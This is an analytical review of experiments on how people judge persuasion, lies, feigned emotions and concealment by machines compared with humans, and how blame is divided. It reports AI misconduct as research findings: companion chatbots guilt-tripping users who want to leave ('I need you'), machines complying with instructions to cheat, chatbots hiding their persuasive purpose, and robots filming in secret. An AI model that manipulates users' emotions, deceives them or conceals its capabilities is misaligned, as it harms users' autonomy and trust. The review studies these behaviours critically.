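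The researchers interpret this second dimension as concern with whether the message is true. This fits the appeals to pride in the bystander and footbridge dilemmas, which are true about the trolley and fell on the same side as the arguments. But the appeals to guilt are equally true about the trolley, and they fell in the middle, as did the appeal to pride in the catastrophe. Truth therefore can't fully explain the dimension, which might partly reflect a disagreement about whether Alex should have to know that someone will die. Guerini and colleagues add that this pattern was also the same for the human and the machine.

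### Objecting to machine persuasion in general but not in particular

Stock and colleagues then ran a second study with 237 people in the United States, recruited online with a controlled mix of ages and genders. It repeated most of the first study and added a question about whether it is morally acceptable for machines to persuade people. Although 81% said it was not, this general attitude had no effect on how participants judged the specific messages. The American participants ranked the messages much as the Italian students had, with lies again doing surprisingly well, and neither age nor gender made a difference.

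Stock and colleagues call the general attitude a "prejudice" because it disappears when people consider an actual case. This conclusion may be premature, since people asked about machine persuasion in the abstract might think of advertising or political propaganda. They could consistently object to those while allowing a surveillance system to shout a warning when five people are about to die. The finding would then mean that people make exceptions for emergencies. Also, if 81% of 237 people objected, only about 45 did not, and a comparison with such a small group could detect only fairly large differences.

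The 81% figure also has no equivalent from the same question asked about human persuaders. Some people feel uneasy about anyone who sets out to persuade others, so the figure alone cannot show how much of the objection is to machines.

The evidence that people judge human and machine persuaders alike in these dilemmas comes only from the first study, of 124 Italian students. The paper's summary table lists the comparison between humans and machines for that study alone. The paper refers to the views of the second study's participants on machine-performed persuasion, so the second study may not have included a human persuader. Stock and colleagues cite the full report of the second study, *Prejudices and attitudes toward persuasion systems*, as an unpublished manuscript.

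The second study does show how much people differ. Stock and colleagues sorted the participants into three groups by their pattern of answers. The first group (33%) saw no moral value in machine persuasion and rejected it in nearly all cases. The second (38%) was neutral about persuasion in general and comparatively tolerant of lies. The third (29%) was favourable to persuasion and preferred plain argument. The first group is much smaller than the 81% who objected in principle, which suggests that many people who disapprove of persuasive machines will still accept particular things a machine says.

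### Later experiments on human and machine persuaders

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published another experiment in which participants judge whether arguments, emotional appeals and lies are morally acceptable when used by a human and when used by a machine. Several recent studies examine part of this comparison.

The largest study, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), found a clear difference between responses to human and AI persuaders. It surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain in February and March 2026, when most participants would have known what talking to a chatbot was like. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposite side that wanted to contact them. The contact would be with either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and its aim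 would be either to inform or to persuade.

Participants found contact by a chatbot less acceptable than contact by a human, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. Both differences are moderate, at a little under 0.4 standard deviations. Switching from informing to persuading lowered acceptability by about as much (0.50 and 0.57 points). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that people would particularly resent persuasion by a machine, but this drop in acceptability did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans in either country. The Italian result was similar in that the ranking of the messages did not depend on who delivered them.

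The Italian study could well have been too small to detect a difference of this size. Sample size probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement about agent type, though, because the study's figures lean slightly in the machine's favour, if the columns are in the expected order. The situations also differ. People are used to automatic warnings on the railway, whereas a political campaigner is supposed to believe in the cause. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found some support for the point about campaigners in an unplanned analysis. When participants considered whether this was how campaigns should operate, the use of AI counted against the campaign more than the aim of persuading did. The aim of persuading counted more when they considered whether the campaign threatened their freedom to make up their own minds.

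The political study also asked about a general practice, whereas the Italian one asked about a few words in an emergency. The political study's question is therefore closer to the general one that 81% of the Americans answered unfavourably. This difference could reconcile the findings if people object to machine persuaders in general but forget the objection when judging a specific message with five lives at stake. However, general attitudes did carry over in the political study. In both countries, participants who considered AI riskier rated the chatbot's approach lower relative to the human's. This is in some tension with the claim by Stock and colleagues that general attitudes have no influence, although thinking AI is risky is not quite the same as thinking machine persuasion is wrong.

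The closest comparison for lies comes from *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, in which Cruz, Chen and colleagues asked American online workers in early 2023 about deception meant to help the person deceived. In the scenarios, a human or a robot falsely encourages an older adult who is learning to sort pills, falsely promises to catch a child who jumps into a pool, or secretly lets an opponent win or cheat at Connect 4. The table shows the share of answers that accepted the deception in the two text-only surveys.

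| Deception | By a human | By a robot |
|---|---|---|
| False encouragement while an older adult sorts pills | 24% | 14% |
| False promise to catch a child | 29% | 18% |
| Letting an older adult win or cheat at a game | 62% | 60% |
| Letting a child win or cheat at a game | 71% | 51% |

Cruz and colleagues conclude that people judged deception by robots and by humans similarly. Their own figures make that doubtful, because acceptance of the robot was at least ten points lower in three of the four cases, and they report no statistical test of the difference. But the figures can't establish that people judge robots and humans differently either, because the human and robot versions were separate surveys, sent nearly three weeks apart to different people without random assignment. Each of the 80-odd people in a survey also gave several answers, so the percentages reflect fewer independent opinions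 than they seem to.

The reasons participants gave hint at a stricter standard for robots. Among those who rejected any deception in the pill-sorting case, 38% of the robot group wrote that a robot must always tell the truth, while 24% of the human group wrote that lying is wrong and people should hear the truth.

Most participants in the survey rejected the lies about pills and swimming, whoever told them, although both lies were supposed to help the listener. The most common objections were that the lie could get the listener killed or would teach a child to distrust adults. Participants may have been more tolerant of the footbridge lie because it puts Alex in no physical danger, even though it leads to the large man's death.

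Other recent experiments vary what the machine says or discloses but include no human persuader. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a real chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot used facts and evidence and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. A prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated hardly changed how manipulated people felt, unsurprisingly, since at least 98% of each group already knew they were talking to an AI. When the researchers also disclosed the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its purpose, participants felt more manipulated and found the campaign's methods less acceptable, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The conversation also changed their opinions only half as much. People can apparently find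 an argument less acceptable when they learn that the speaker meant to hide its purpose. This could not happen in the footbridge case, where the voice's purpose was obvious.

Research on emotional appeals by machines is patchier. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) had 1,186 Americans read a user's goodbye to a companion chatbot and one of six replies, five of which used tactics such as guilt or the fear of missing out. It measured how manipulative the reply seemed, but every reply came from an AI, so the results don't show whether people would judge a human differently. In an experiment by He, Li and Cummings (2024), 76 people talked to a chatbot that represented a charity and used either a logical or an emotional appeal. When the chatbot had no name or life story, people were more willing to donate after the logical appeal. That matches the Italian preference for argument over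 emotion, but the sample was very small and willingness to donate is not a measure of moral acceptability.

Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes three studies, the first with 345 participants, that compared human and AI narrators of emotional fundraising appeals. The human sometimes fared worse. When a person told their own story to raise money, readers became a little suspicious, as though the speaker had an interest in moving them. The same first-person story from an AI did not arouse that suspicion. The researchers were measuring how well the appeals worked, and readers who are less suspicious of a machine might still think, if asked, that it should not tell such a story.

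## Machines that fake feelings or hide what they do

The appeals to pride and guilt in the footbridge study are about Alex's feelings, so the stationmaster and the surveillance system can make them equally honestly. An emotional display is about the speaker's own feelings. A shop assistant who drops a couch on his foot and says "that hurts" is probably telling the truth, but the same words from a robot are false if the robot feels nothing.

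That causes trouble for any experiment that tries to change only the agent. Kneer could give the human and the robot receptionist the same sentence because it was about Mary's whereabouts, which don't depend on who is speaking. But "that hurts" can be true when a human says it and false when a robot does. If participants then judge the robot more harshly, they may be objecting to the falsehood rather than to the robot.

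### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Comparing the robot with a human who also fakes pain to get out of carrying the couch would fix this. A fuller experiment would use four stories: a human in pain, a human who pretends to be, a robot described as feeling pain, and a robot that shows pain but feels nothing. Comparing the sincere displays with the fake ones would show how much the falsehood matters, and comparing the human with the robot within each type of display would show how much agent type matters. A robot that feels pain is hypothetical, but participants in the trolley studies accepted an unrealistic scenario too, in which a runaway train carried a deadly virus.

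The listener's expectations would also have to match across the two stories. Most people who hear a man complain of pain assume he is in pain, whereas many would take a robot's complaint for a canned phrase, so the same pretence might fool people in one story but not the other. The speaker's state of mind is harder to match. A human who fakes pain knows he is faking, but a robot might produce the phrase without representing anything about its own condition. Kneer avoided a similar difficulty by telling participants what the robot knew and thought, and a story about pain could do the same.

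Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, argue that machines deceive whenever they claim emotions or intentions, because they cannot have them. Their scale runs from machines with no humanlike design, through robots that look human but keep reminding people that they are robots, to systems that claim feelings and a lasting self. They would permit such claims only in life-or-death cases, for example to tell a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die". They also say they are agnostic about whether AI could be sentient, which is hard to reconcile with calling artificial selfhood a lie. The paper offers a framework for designers but no data on what ordinary people think.

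### Danaher's three kinds of robot deception

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, takes nearly the opposite view of displayed feelings. He starts from a definition of deception that doesn't require a conscious intention to deceive, because robots may mislead people about whether they have intentions. He says a robot deceives when it uses a signal, such as a sentence or a glance, in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and when this serves some further end, either the robot's own or somebody else's.

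He then sorts robot deception by what the signal is about:

- In *external state deception*, the robot misleads people about the world outside it. A medical robot that exaggerates an illness to sell treatment would be doing this.
- In *superficial state deception*, the robot suggests that it has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as pain or affection.
- In *hidden state deception*, the robot conceals a capacity or state that it does have. In one of his examples, a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording.

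Danaher finds deception about the outside world the least philosophically interesting kind of robot deception. He thinks a lie that would be wrong for a human would also be wrong for a robot, and he sees no clear reason to hold a robot to a different standard when a human could justifiably tell the lie. This is a claim about how people ought to judge. He acknowledges experiments in which people expect different things from robots and humans, but replies that these only describe people's attitudes.

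Danaher argues that a robot's displays of feeling are usually not deceptive. He bases this on what he calls ethical behaviourism, a view about evidence. Nobody can look inside another mind, so Danaher's partner has to judge his love for her by how he behaves. To the objection that a human body or brain provides better evidence than behaviour, he responds with the example of a person who behaves normally but turns out to have no brain tissue. He doubts that anyone would start dismissing that person's feelings. So if a robot behaves consistently, and in enough different ways, as though it were fond of someone, that person is entitled to treat the fondness as real. The display becomes deceptive when it clashes with the rest of the robot's behaviour.

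This argument seems more persuasive for a companion with years of rich behaviour than for an isolated remark. A robot that says it will be sore tomorrow and then lifts couches all the next day without discomfort would fail Danaher's test of consistency. People also know things about robots that they don't know about one another, such as that a company may have scripted a robot's affection to sell subscriptions.

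Danaher considers concealed capacities the most serious problem, and sometimes a form of betrayal. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying something in a shop, and thick ones, such as friendship, which rest on a shared history and a sense of belonging. Thick relations carry duties of loyalty, and betrayal gives the victim reason to rethink what the relationship meant. Companies market some robots as companions and carers, and people share parts of their lives with them. Danaher concludes that such a robot owes its user loyalty, and that secretly working against the user is worse than ordinary digital spying. As he points out, this depends on his argument about displayed feelings, because there would be no relationship to betray if all friendship with robots were fake.

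### A care robot, a cleaning robot and a shop robot

Rosero and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, turned Danaher's three categories into stories and had 498 people recruited online read one each. The participants reported little experience with robots (an average of 24.5 out of 100), so they mostly had to imagine the machines they were judging.

In the first story, a robot does household chores and basic medical checks for Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. Maria asks when her husband will be home. The robot knows he died about three years ago and that reminding her could be painful, and it tells her he will be home soon. In the second, Alex stays in a holiday rental where a cleaning robot secretly records video while it works. In the third, researchers place a robot in a home goods store to study relationships between workers. While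 helping an employee called Anita carry a large couch, the robot complains that it will be "feeling really sore tomorrow". Anita is concerned, tells it to stop and finds another worker to help. The story states that this robot cannot have feelings.

Participants rated how much they approved of the robot's behaviour, from −100 to 100, and how deceptive the robot was, from 0 to 100. They also said whether the behaviour was deceptive, how they would justify it, and whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

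| | Lie to Maria | Secret filming | Feigned soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Called it deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Gave one of the common justifications | 58% | 24% | 27% |
| Named another deceiver | 21% | 80% | 25% |

People rated the lie and the feigned soreness about equally deceptive, but their approval of the two differed by 62 points. Which story people read accounted for 35% of the variation in approval but only 6% of the variation in deceptiveness ratings. Asking people how deceptive an act is, then, is a poor way to learn whether they think it is acceptable.

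Participants' justifications help to explain the gap. For the lie to Maria, 64 people said it prevented harm and 34 others said it spared her feelings. Only ten said it could not be justified. For the filming, 23 people mentioned safety (there had been robberies in the area) and 15 suggested the robot was checking the quality of its own work, but 58 said nothing could justify it. Nearly everyone who defended the feigned soreness said the robot was trying to bond with its co-workers, while 38 people said the pretence could not be justified. Another 46 said the robot was only following its programming or could not deceive, compared with 14 who said this about the lie.

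In the filming story, 111 people named the owner or manager of the property as another deceiver. Participants usually named the programmer in the story about Maria, and some suspected Anita or her colleagues in the shop story. The question was about who else had deceived, which is close to, but not the same as, who else was responsible.

Rosero and colleagues had expected more people to be unsure about feigned feelings, because philosophers disagree about them. But 23% were unsure whether the soreness was deceptive, about the same as for the lie (22%) and the filming (20%). A majority disagreed with Danaher and called the display deceptive. However, Danaher thinks an observer can judge whether a robot has feelings only from its behaviour, and the story told participants that this robot had none. Anita's case included no such statement. The robot's complaint also got it out of a heavy job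 that somebody else then had to do, and participants may have disliked that as much as the false feeling.

The strong disapproval of the filming fits Danaher's ranking, and the researchers suggest that participants may have experienced it as a betrayal. But Alex is a guest who has only just met the cleaning robot, so there is almost no relationship to betray. Secret filming in someone's bedroom or kitchen is also a serious invasion of privacy, whoever does it. People presumably wouldn't mind if a robot hid a harmless capacity, such as the ability to detect smoke. Because the stories differ in setting, motive, victim and harm, they can't show that people object more to concealed capacities in general than to lies.

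Rosero also cautions in AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) that vignettes provide only a baseline for later experiments with real or simulated robots. Some participants may not have been judging the intended act. When asked which behaviour they had in mind, 60% to 72% of each group clearly named the lie, the recording or the expressions of pain.

### The same three acts by a human

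None of the 498 people judged a human. The comparison with humans comes from an earlier pilot, in which Rosero and colleagues tested early drafts of the stories on 345 participants. Each participant read one story, with either a robot or a human as the deceiver, and said whether the behaviour was deceptive.

| Act | Agent | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | Human | 42% | 24% | 35% |
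| Lie to Maria | Robot | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| Secret filming | Human | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Secret filming | Robot | 70% | 13% | 18% |
| Feigned soreness | Human | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Feigned soreness | Robot | 31% | 29% | 40% |

The pattern of answers differed significantly between the human and the robot for the lie and the feigned soreness, but not for the filming. The researchers report a Cramér's V of .25 for the lie and .33 for the soreness. Cramér's V measures the size of the difference on the same 0-to-1 scale as the phi in Kneer's study. The counts behind the table give about .30 for the lie, so one of the published numbers may be slightly off, but the conclusion is the same.

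Participants were much more likely to call the lie deceptive when the robot told it, but much more likely to call the display of soreness deceptive when it came from the human. The researchers suggest that people may be more ready to believe a robot is deceiving because it isn't human. That could explain the answers about the lie, but it predicts the wrong result for the soreness.

The result for the lie seems to conflict with the hotel study, where participants were as ready to call the robot's false claim a lie as the man's. The word "deceptive" may be the reason, because it sounds like an accusation and people may hesitate to apply it to someone who is being kind to a woman with dementia. The researchers allowed for such answers by including a category in their coding instructions for participants who mention the lie but say it wasn't deceptive, given the circumstances. Perhaps participants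 assumed that a human carer lied out of compassion and were less willing to assume this of a robot. If so, the difference comes from the motives participants inferred, and Kneer's mundane story about a manager and her paperwork gave people little reason to infer any.

The soreness example has the same matching problem. A worker who says he will be sore tomorrow is normally sincere, so it is odd that 64% called the human deceptive. Either the story made clear that he was pretending, or participants were reacting to something else. The second is quite likely, because only about 30% of those who read the human or the robot version identified the expressions of pain as the deceptive act. In the later robot story, researchers place the worker in the shop to study the staff. If the pilot's human was there on the same terms, he was something of an undercover agent, and participants could reasonably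 have called that deceptive.

The researchers thought the shop story was ambiguous and revised it. In the main study, 55% called the robot's display deceptive, up from 31% in the pilot, while the figure for the robot's lie fell from 71% to 55%. The samples differed, but changing the wording seems able to shift the answers by nearly as much as changing the agent.

The robot's figure for the filming is 11 points higher in the table, but groups of 56 people are too small to reliably distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

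The researchers also didn't ask about approval, wrongness or blame in the pilot. They added a question about approval in a second pilot, which used only robots. So this work shows that agent type can affect whether people see an act as deceptive, at least in these drafts, but not whether they would condemn a human and a robot differently for it.

### Identical messages of sympathy

Experiments on empathy come closer to holding the act fixed, because researchers can show everyone the same text and change only the stated author. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies of this kind, with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional situation of their own and received a sympathetic reply. An AI wrote every reply, but each was labelled as coming from either a human or an AI.

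Participants found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Even among people who received a "human" reply, those who suspected that an AI had helped to write it rated it lower. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, as one would expect if people are responding to whether the words are true. "That sounds like a difficult week" is equally accurate whoever says it, but the accuracy of "my heart aches for you" depends on the speaker. The studies measured perceived empathy, comfort and people's choice of whom to talk to, but not whether people thought it was wrong for an AI to send such a message.

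*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found smaller effects. Participants read relationship advice written by humans or by GPT-4, a language model, and labelled, sometimes falsely, as human or AI. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label made no significant difference to any rating, although average ratings were lower under the AI label than the human label in every comparison. Nearly a third of the original participants could not correctly recall their instructions, so the label may have been easy to miss.

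The second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. This time the AI label lowered ratings of the advice's overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 on a five-point scale, and ratings of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08. For emotional empathy, participants rated whether the author seemed to experience emotions or situations similar to the advice seeker's. People who think AI has no emotions and has never been through a break-up should give a lower rating under the AI label, so the drop needn't reflect prejudice. The lower quality rating is harder to explain this way. Again, participants rated liking and perceived empathy and weren't asked for a moral judgement.

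The advice itself also affects these ratings, along with the label. Festor and colleagues found that readers preferred GPT-4's advice to the human advice under either label. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, which compared replies to medical questions, readers also found the chatbot's replies more empathic than the physicians', but rated any reply higher if they believed a physician had written it.

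In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) had participants choose repeatedly between a deck of replies marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI". Participants picked the human deck more often, but rated the AI replies higher when they did choose them. The labels were accurate and the two decks held different texts, so the ratings reflect the quality of the writing as well as its source. Wenger and colleagues measured preference and perceived quality, and people can prefer human comfort without thinking artificial comfort is morally wrong.

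### Companion chatbots at the moment of goodbye

Companion chatbots combine displays of emotion with appeals to the user's emotions. The experiments in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reused a real app's reply to a user who was leaving: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The reply claims that the chatbot has feelings and uses that claim to make the user feel guilty.

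The researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six companion apps. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. In a later experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot based on GPT-4, said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. People who received the neutral farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average, compared with 98 seconds for those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" and 42 seconds for those told "I need you".

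This part of the work measured behaviour. Curiosity and anger explained much of why people stayed in the conversation, while enjoyment and guilt did not. Many people were also being polite. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 43% of participants answered courteously, although three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

In the survey where participants read one of these replies and rated how manipulative it was, they also rated whether the company deserved to be sued, which is somewhat closer to a moral judgement. On a 100-point scale, the average was 17 after a neutral reply, 31 after "I need you", and 37 after a reply in which the chatbot described grabbing the user by the arm. The teasing "one more thing" also scored 17, even though participants recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral reply and it had been the most effective at keeping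 people in the conversation. So how strongly a tactic influences people doesn't reliably predict how much they condemn it.

These ratings concern the company, and they don't show whether "I need you" drew a harsher response because a machine falsely claimed to need someone or because the message was clingy. In online discussions afterwards, some participants in the earlier experiment compared the chatbot to possessive friends and former partners, which suggests that clinginess was at least part of the reason. But a former partner who said "I need you" may well have meant it. A closer human comparison would be a chat service worker, paid by the minute, who feels nothing for the customer and types the same plea to keep the conversation going.

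## Who benefits from the deception and who is held responsible

Machines usually deceive on somebody's behalf. When a companion chatbot pleads with a user to stay, the company behind the app benefits. The hotel robot lies for Mary's convenience. Most people who read about the cleaning robot that secretly filmed also named its owner or manager as a deceiver.

People can judge a deception more harshly than the machine that carried it out. Someone might find a chatbot's deceptive plea disgraceful but blame the company for all of it and give the chatbot a low blame rating. A researcher who asked only about the chatbot would conclude that this person is lenient towards machines.

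*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes an experiment in which people instructed human or machine agents to act for them. When told to cheat as much as possible, the machines overwhelmingly complied, while the humans were much more likely to refuse and stay honest, although they would have earned more by complying. A company that wants to mislead its customers may therefore find machines more likely to comply than employees. If the public also blames the company less for what a machine does, the company has a second reason to use one.

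### Deceiving as part of the job

Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023), in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, studied humans and machines that deceive on someone else's behalf at work. They recruited 810 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, as Kneer had, and kept the 424 who passed the attention checks and finished the survey. They probably ran the survey before ChatGPT was released. The machines in their stories are hypothetical AI systems with all the skills of a human professional.

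Each participant read five stories, in which the deceiver was always human or always an AI. The deceivers were a manager's secretary, a company's marketing expert, a client's lawyer, and spokespersons for a large pharmaceutical company and for a government. The participant's position also varied. The deceiver misled somebody else for the participant's benefit, misled the participant for somebody else's benefit, or acted in a story where both sides were strangers to the participant. Participants were randomly assigned to one of six groups, one for each combination of deceiver type and position.

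The marketing machine "would never give any incorrect or false information". But it has realised that most people think a quarter is more than a third, and it uses this mistake to make its company's offer look like better value than a competitor's. For example, a burger chain could sell a quarter-pound burger at the price of a rival's third-pound one. Like the doctor who truthfully says she saw the son in good health yesterday, the machine misleads without lying. The trick relies on the customers' own bad arithmetic, which may be why some people would find it forgivable.

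Participants rated how permissible the deceiver's behaviour was, how permissible it was to use the deceiver's services, how willing they would be to acquire those services and how much they would trust the deceiver. They then imagined that the deception had been discovered, and rated how responsible each party was. All ratings were from 0 to 10. The table shows how the ratings changed when the deceiver was an AI instead of a human, after adjusting for participants' backgrounds.

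| Rating | AI compared with human | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility of the deceiver's behaviour | +0.02 | −0.33 to 0.37 |
| Permissibility of using the deceiver's services | +0.04 | −0.37 to 0.45 |
| Trust in the deceiver | −0.01 | −0.42 to 0.40 |
| Willingness to acquire the services | +0.03 | −0.38 to 0.44 |
| Responsibility of the beneficiary | −0.53 | −0.91 to −0.16 |
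| Responsibility of the deceiver | −0.30 | −0.65 to 0.05 |

Sarkadi and colleagues give the interval for the beneficiary, and the other five intervals are calculated from their standard errors. The first four differences are tiny. The only statistically significant difference is that participants held the beneficiary less responsible when the deceiver was an AI (p = .006), and it would remain significant after correcting for the six comparisons.

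Participants also held the AI deceiver slightly less responsible than the human one, but this difference was not significant. The paper's discussion nevertheless treats it as real, and explains that a human could have chosen another job, whereas people built the marketing machine only to promote a business. That explanation is reasonable, but it would lead one to expect participants to hold the business more responsible for what its machine did, and they held it less responsible.

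A simpler explanation is that only the AI version offered a third party to hold responsible, the machine's developers. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could hold the developers responsible without lowering the beneficiary's rating. Many may have lowered it anyway, because people naturally think of responsibility as something to share out. Putting the sample's average characteristics into the published regression gives the developers a responsibility rating of about 7 out of 10, similar to the ratings for the machine and the beneficiary. A fairer comparison would give the human deceiver a third party as well, such as the agency that trained the marketing expert.

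Participants' responses did not differ significantly on any measure according to whether the deception helped them, was aimed at them or involved only strangers. This is surprising, since people might be expected to mind being tricked more than reading about a trick. Perhaps an imagined trick is too mild to annoy anyone. The published analysis also doesn't test whether the effect of the beneficiary differs between machine and human deceivers, so it can't show whether people object more to being deceived themselves by a machine than by a human.

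### The 386 missing participants

Sarkadi and colleagues lost 48% of the people they recruited. Excluding inattentive participants is sensible because careless answers tend to blur real differences, but losing this many has drawbacks.

The loss of participants could have biased the results, because randomly assigned groups stay comparable only if similar people drop out of each. Since 219 participants rated the developers, the final sample must have included 219 people who read about an AI and 205 who read about a human. The two groups therefore probably lost similar numbers of participants, but they could still have lost different kinds of people. For example, if people who found the idea of a lying machine silly clicked through the AI stories without reading them and were dropped, those who remained would be unusually willing to take the machine seriously.

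The smaller sample also made the estimates less precise. With 810 usable participants, the standard errors would have been more than a quarter smaller, and a difference of −0.30 in the deceiver's responsibility would have been significant. The differences in permissibility and trust are so close to zero that a larger sample would probably not have changed the conclusion, unless the missing participants would have answered quite differently.

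A failure rate this high also raises doubts about the people who passed. Participants who called themselves more religious gave higher ratings on all seven measures. They found the deception more permissible and trusted the deceivers more, but also held everyone involved, including the developers, more responsible. Someone could hold all of these views at once, but it seems at least as likely that some participants moved every slider to the right, including the one for religiosity.

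The average permissibility rating points the same way. It was about 7 out of 10 for both agent types, which is very high for deception. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest that participants approved because the deceivers were doing what their jobs required, and that may well be part of the reason. But if many participants gave high ratings whatever they read, the human and AI versions would get similar ratings even if attentive people judged them differently. The permissibility result therefore deserves somewhat less confidence than its narrow interval suggests.

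### Whether a machine shields the people who use it

After the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, fares on its rival Lufthansa rose sharply. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, and the president of Germany's Federal Cartel Office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) start from this episode in the preprint of *Hiding Behind Machines* and ask whether companies can hide behind them.

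*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment conducted at a German university in 2019. The 149 participants solved logic puzzles, and each then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. For about half of them the delegate was another person in the room, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people did. Participants could then raise or cut the pay of the person who had made this decision for them by up to €4. They said in advance what they would do depending on whether that person had delegated and whether the answer was right.

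When the answer was right, delegating made no significant difference. When it was wrong, the average payments were as follows.

| Wrong answer came from | Human delegate available | Machine delegate available |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own work | €0.73 | €0.85 |
| The delegate | €0.83 | €1.30 |

Participants were generous even after a failure, and most generous to people whose machine had failed. The 45-cent gap in the machine group was significant (p = .041), but the 10-cent gap in the human group was not (p = .559). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person.

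The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because they include no test of whether the two gaps differ. The gaps differ by about 35 cents, and the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 27 cents for that difference, which gives a p-value of roughly .2. The machine may have provided a better excuse, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The experiment also involved no deception, only a wrong answer to a puzzle that nobody wanted to get wrong. By contrast, a company whose chatbot lies to customers has often asked for the lie or failed to prevent it.

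*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) found that people who followed selfish advice were punished about equally whether the advice came from an AI or a human. In the experiment, 60 people chose between keeping £4 and keeping £2.40 while £1.60 went to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice, written by a human or by GPT-4, that urged them to be selfish or generous. Another 633 people, in the United States, could then spend up to 20 points of their own to reduce a decision-maker's pay. They spent an average of 5.41 points punishing people who had been selfish without advice, 4.35 punishing those who had followed selfish advice from a human, and 4.33 punishing those who had followed it from the AI.

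The evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, evaluators assigned 38% of the responsibility to a human adviser and 36% to an AI adviser. This difference was small but statistically significant (p = .036), and there was no corresponding difference in punishment. Because evaluators could not punish the adviser, the experiment measures only how much an adviser's influence excuses the decision-maker, not how severely people would punish the adviser.

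People can also assign a human more responsibility when the human works with a machine. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told participants about a two-member bank team that had falsified clients' financial information and lent them more than they could afford. Participants divided responsibility between a human employee and a teammate on scales from 0 to 100. The employee's score was 51 when the teammate was another human and about 65 when it was an AI system. The figures were similar when the team had merely misnumbered some files. Participants thought the human had more autonomy than the AI, which explained part of the effect.

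The size of that effect partly reflects the scale. When two employees are described the same way, the only sensible answer is about 50, and any points participants take away from an AI teammate automatically go to the human. Participants also weren't told who had falsified the figures, so they may have assumed that the employee did it, or at least should have noticed.

Control may explain why the human's share fell in one experiment and rose in another. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, by Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could have taken over, even if only in theory. The bank employee was still working beside the AI and could presumably have stepped in, but the German participants could do nothing once they had delegated. A company that writes its chatbot's instructions and can switch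 it off is more like the bank employee.

### Whether blaming one party lets another off

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed agents more if they had violated a norm, and the increase was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whichever was the machine. As of December 2026, the research appears to be available only as a working paper from June 2025.

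The pattern may not carry over to chatbots that deceive, because none of the stories appears to have been about deception and a company and its chatbot do not act independently. If it does, people would blame the company somewhat less when the chatbot made up a lie by itself. If the company had ordered the lie, both would have violated a norm, and there would be less reason to excuse either.

An experiment on car accidents suggests that people may blame a machine less when a human is also at fault. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people about fatal accidents in cars where a human and a machine shared control. If only one of them had made an error, participants put more blame on that driver, whether human or machine. If both had, they blamed the machine less. Deception that a company orders and a machine carries out is more like the second case, although a car accident involves no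 intention to harm.

Blaming one party more doesn't always mean blaming another less. *Hazardous machinery (2023)* reports that people saw a more sophisticated military robot as having more humanlike agency and blamed it more for a civilian's death than a less sophisticated one, but they blamed the humans responsible for the robot's safe operation about equally in both cases. Likewise, *Blaming Humans and Machines (2023)* found that people put a lot of blame on both the developers and the users of harmful algorithms.

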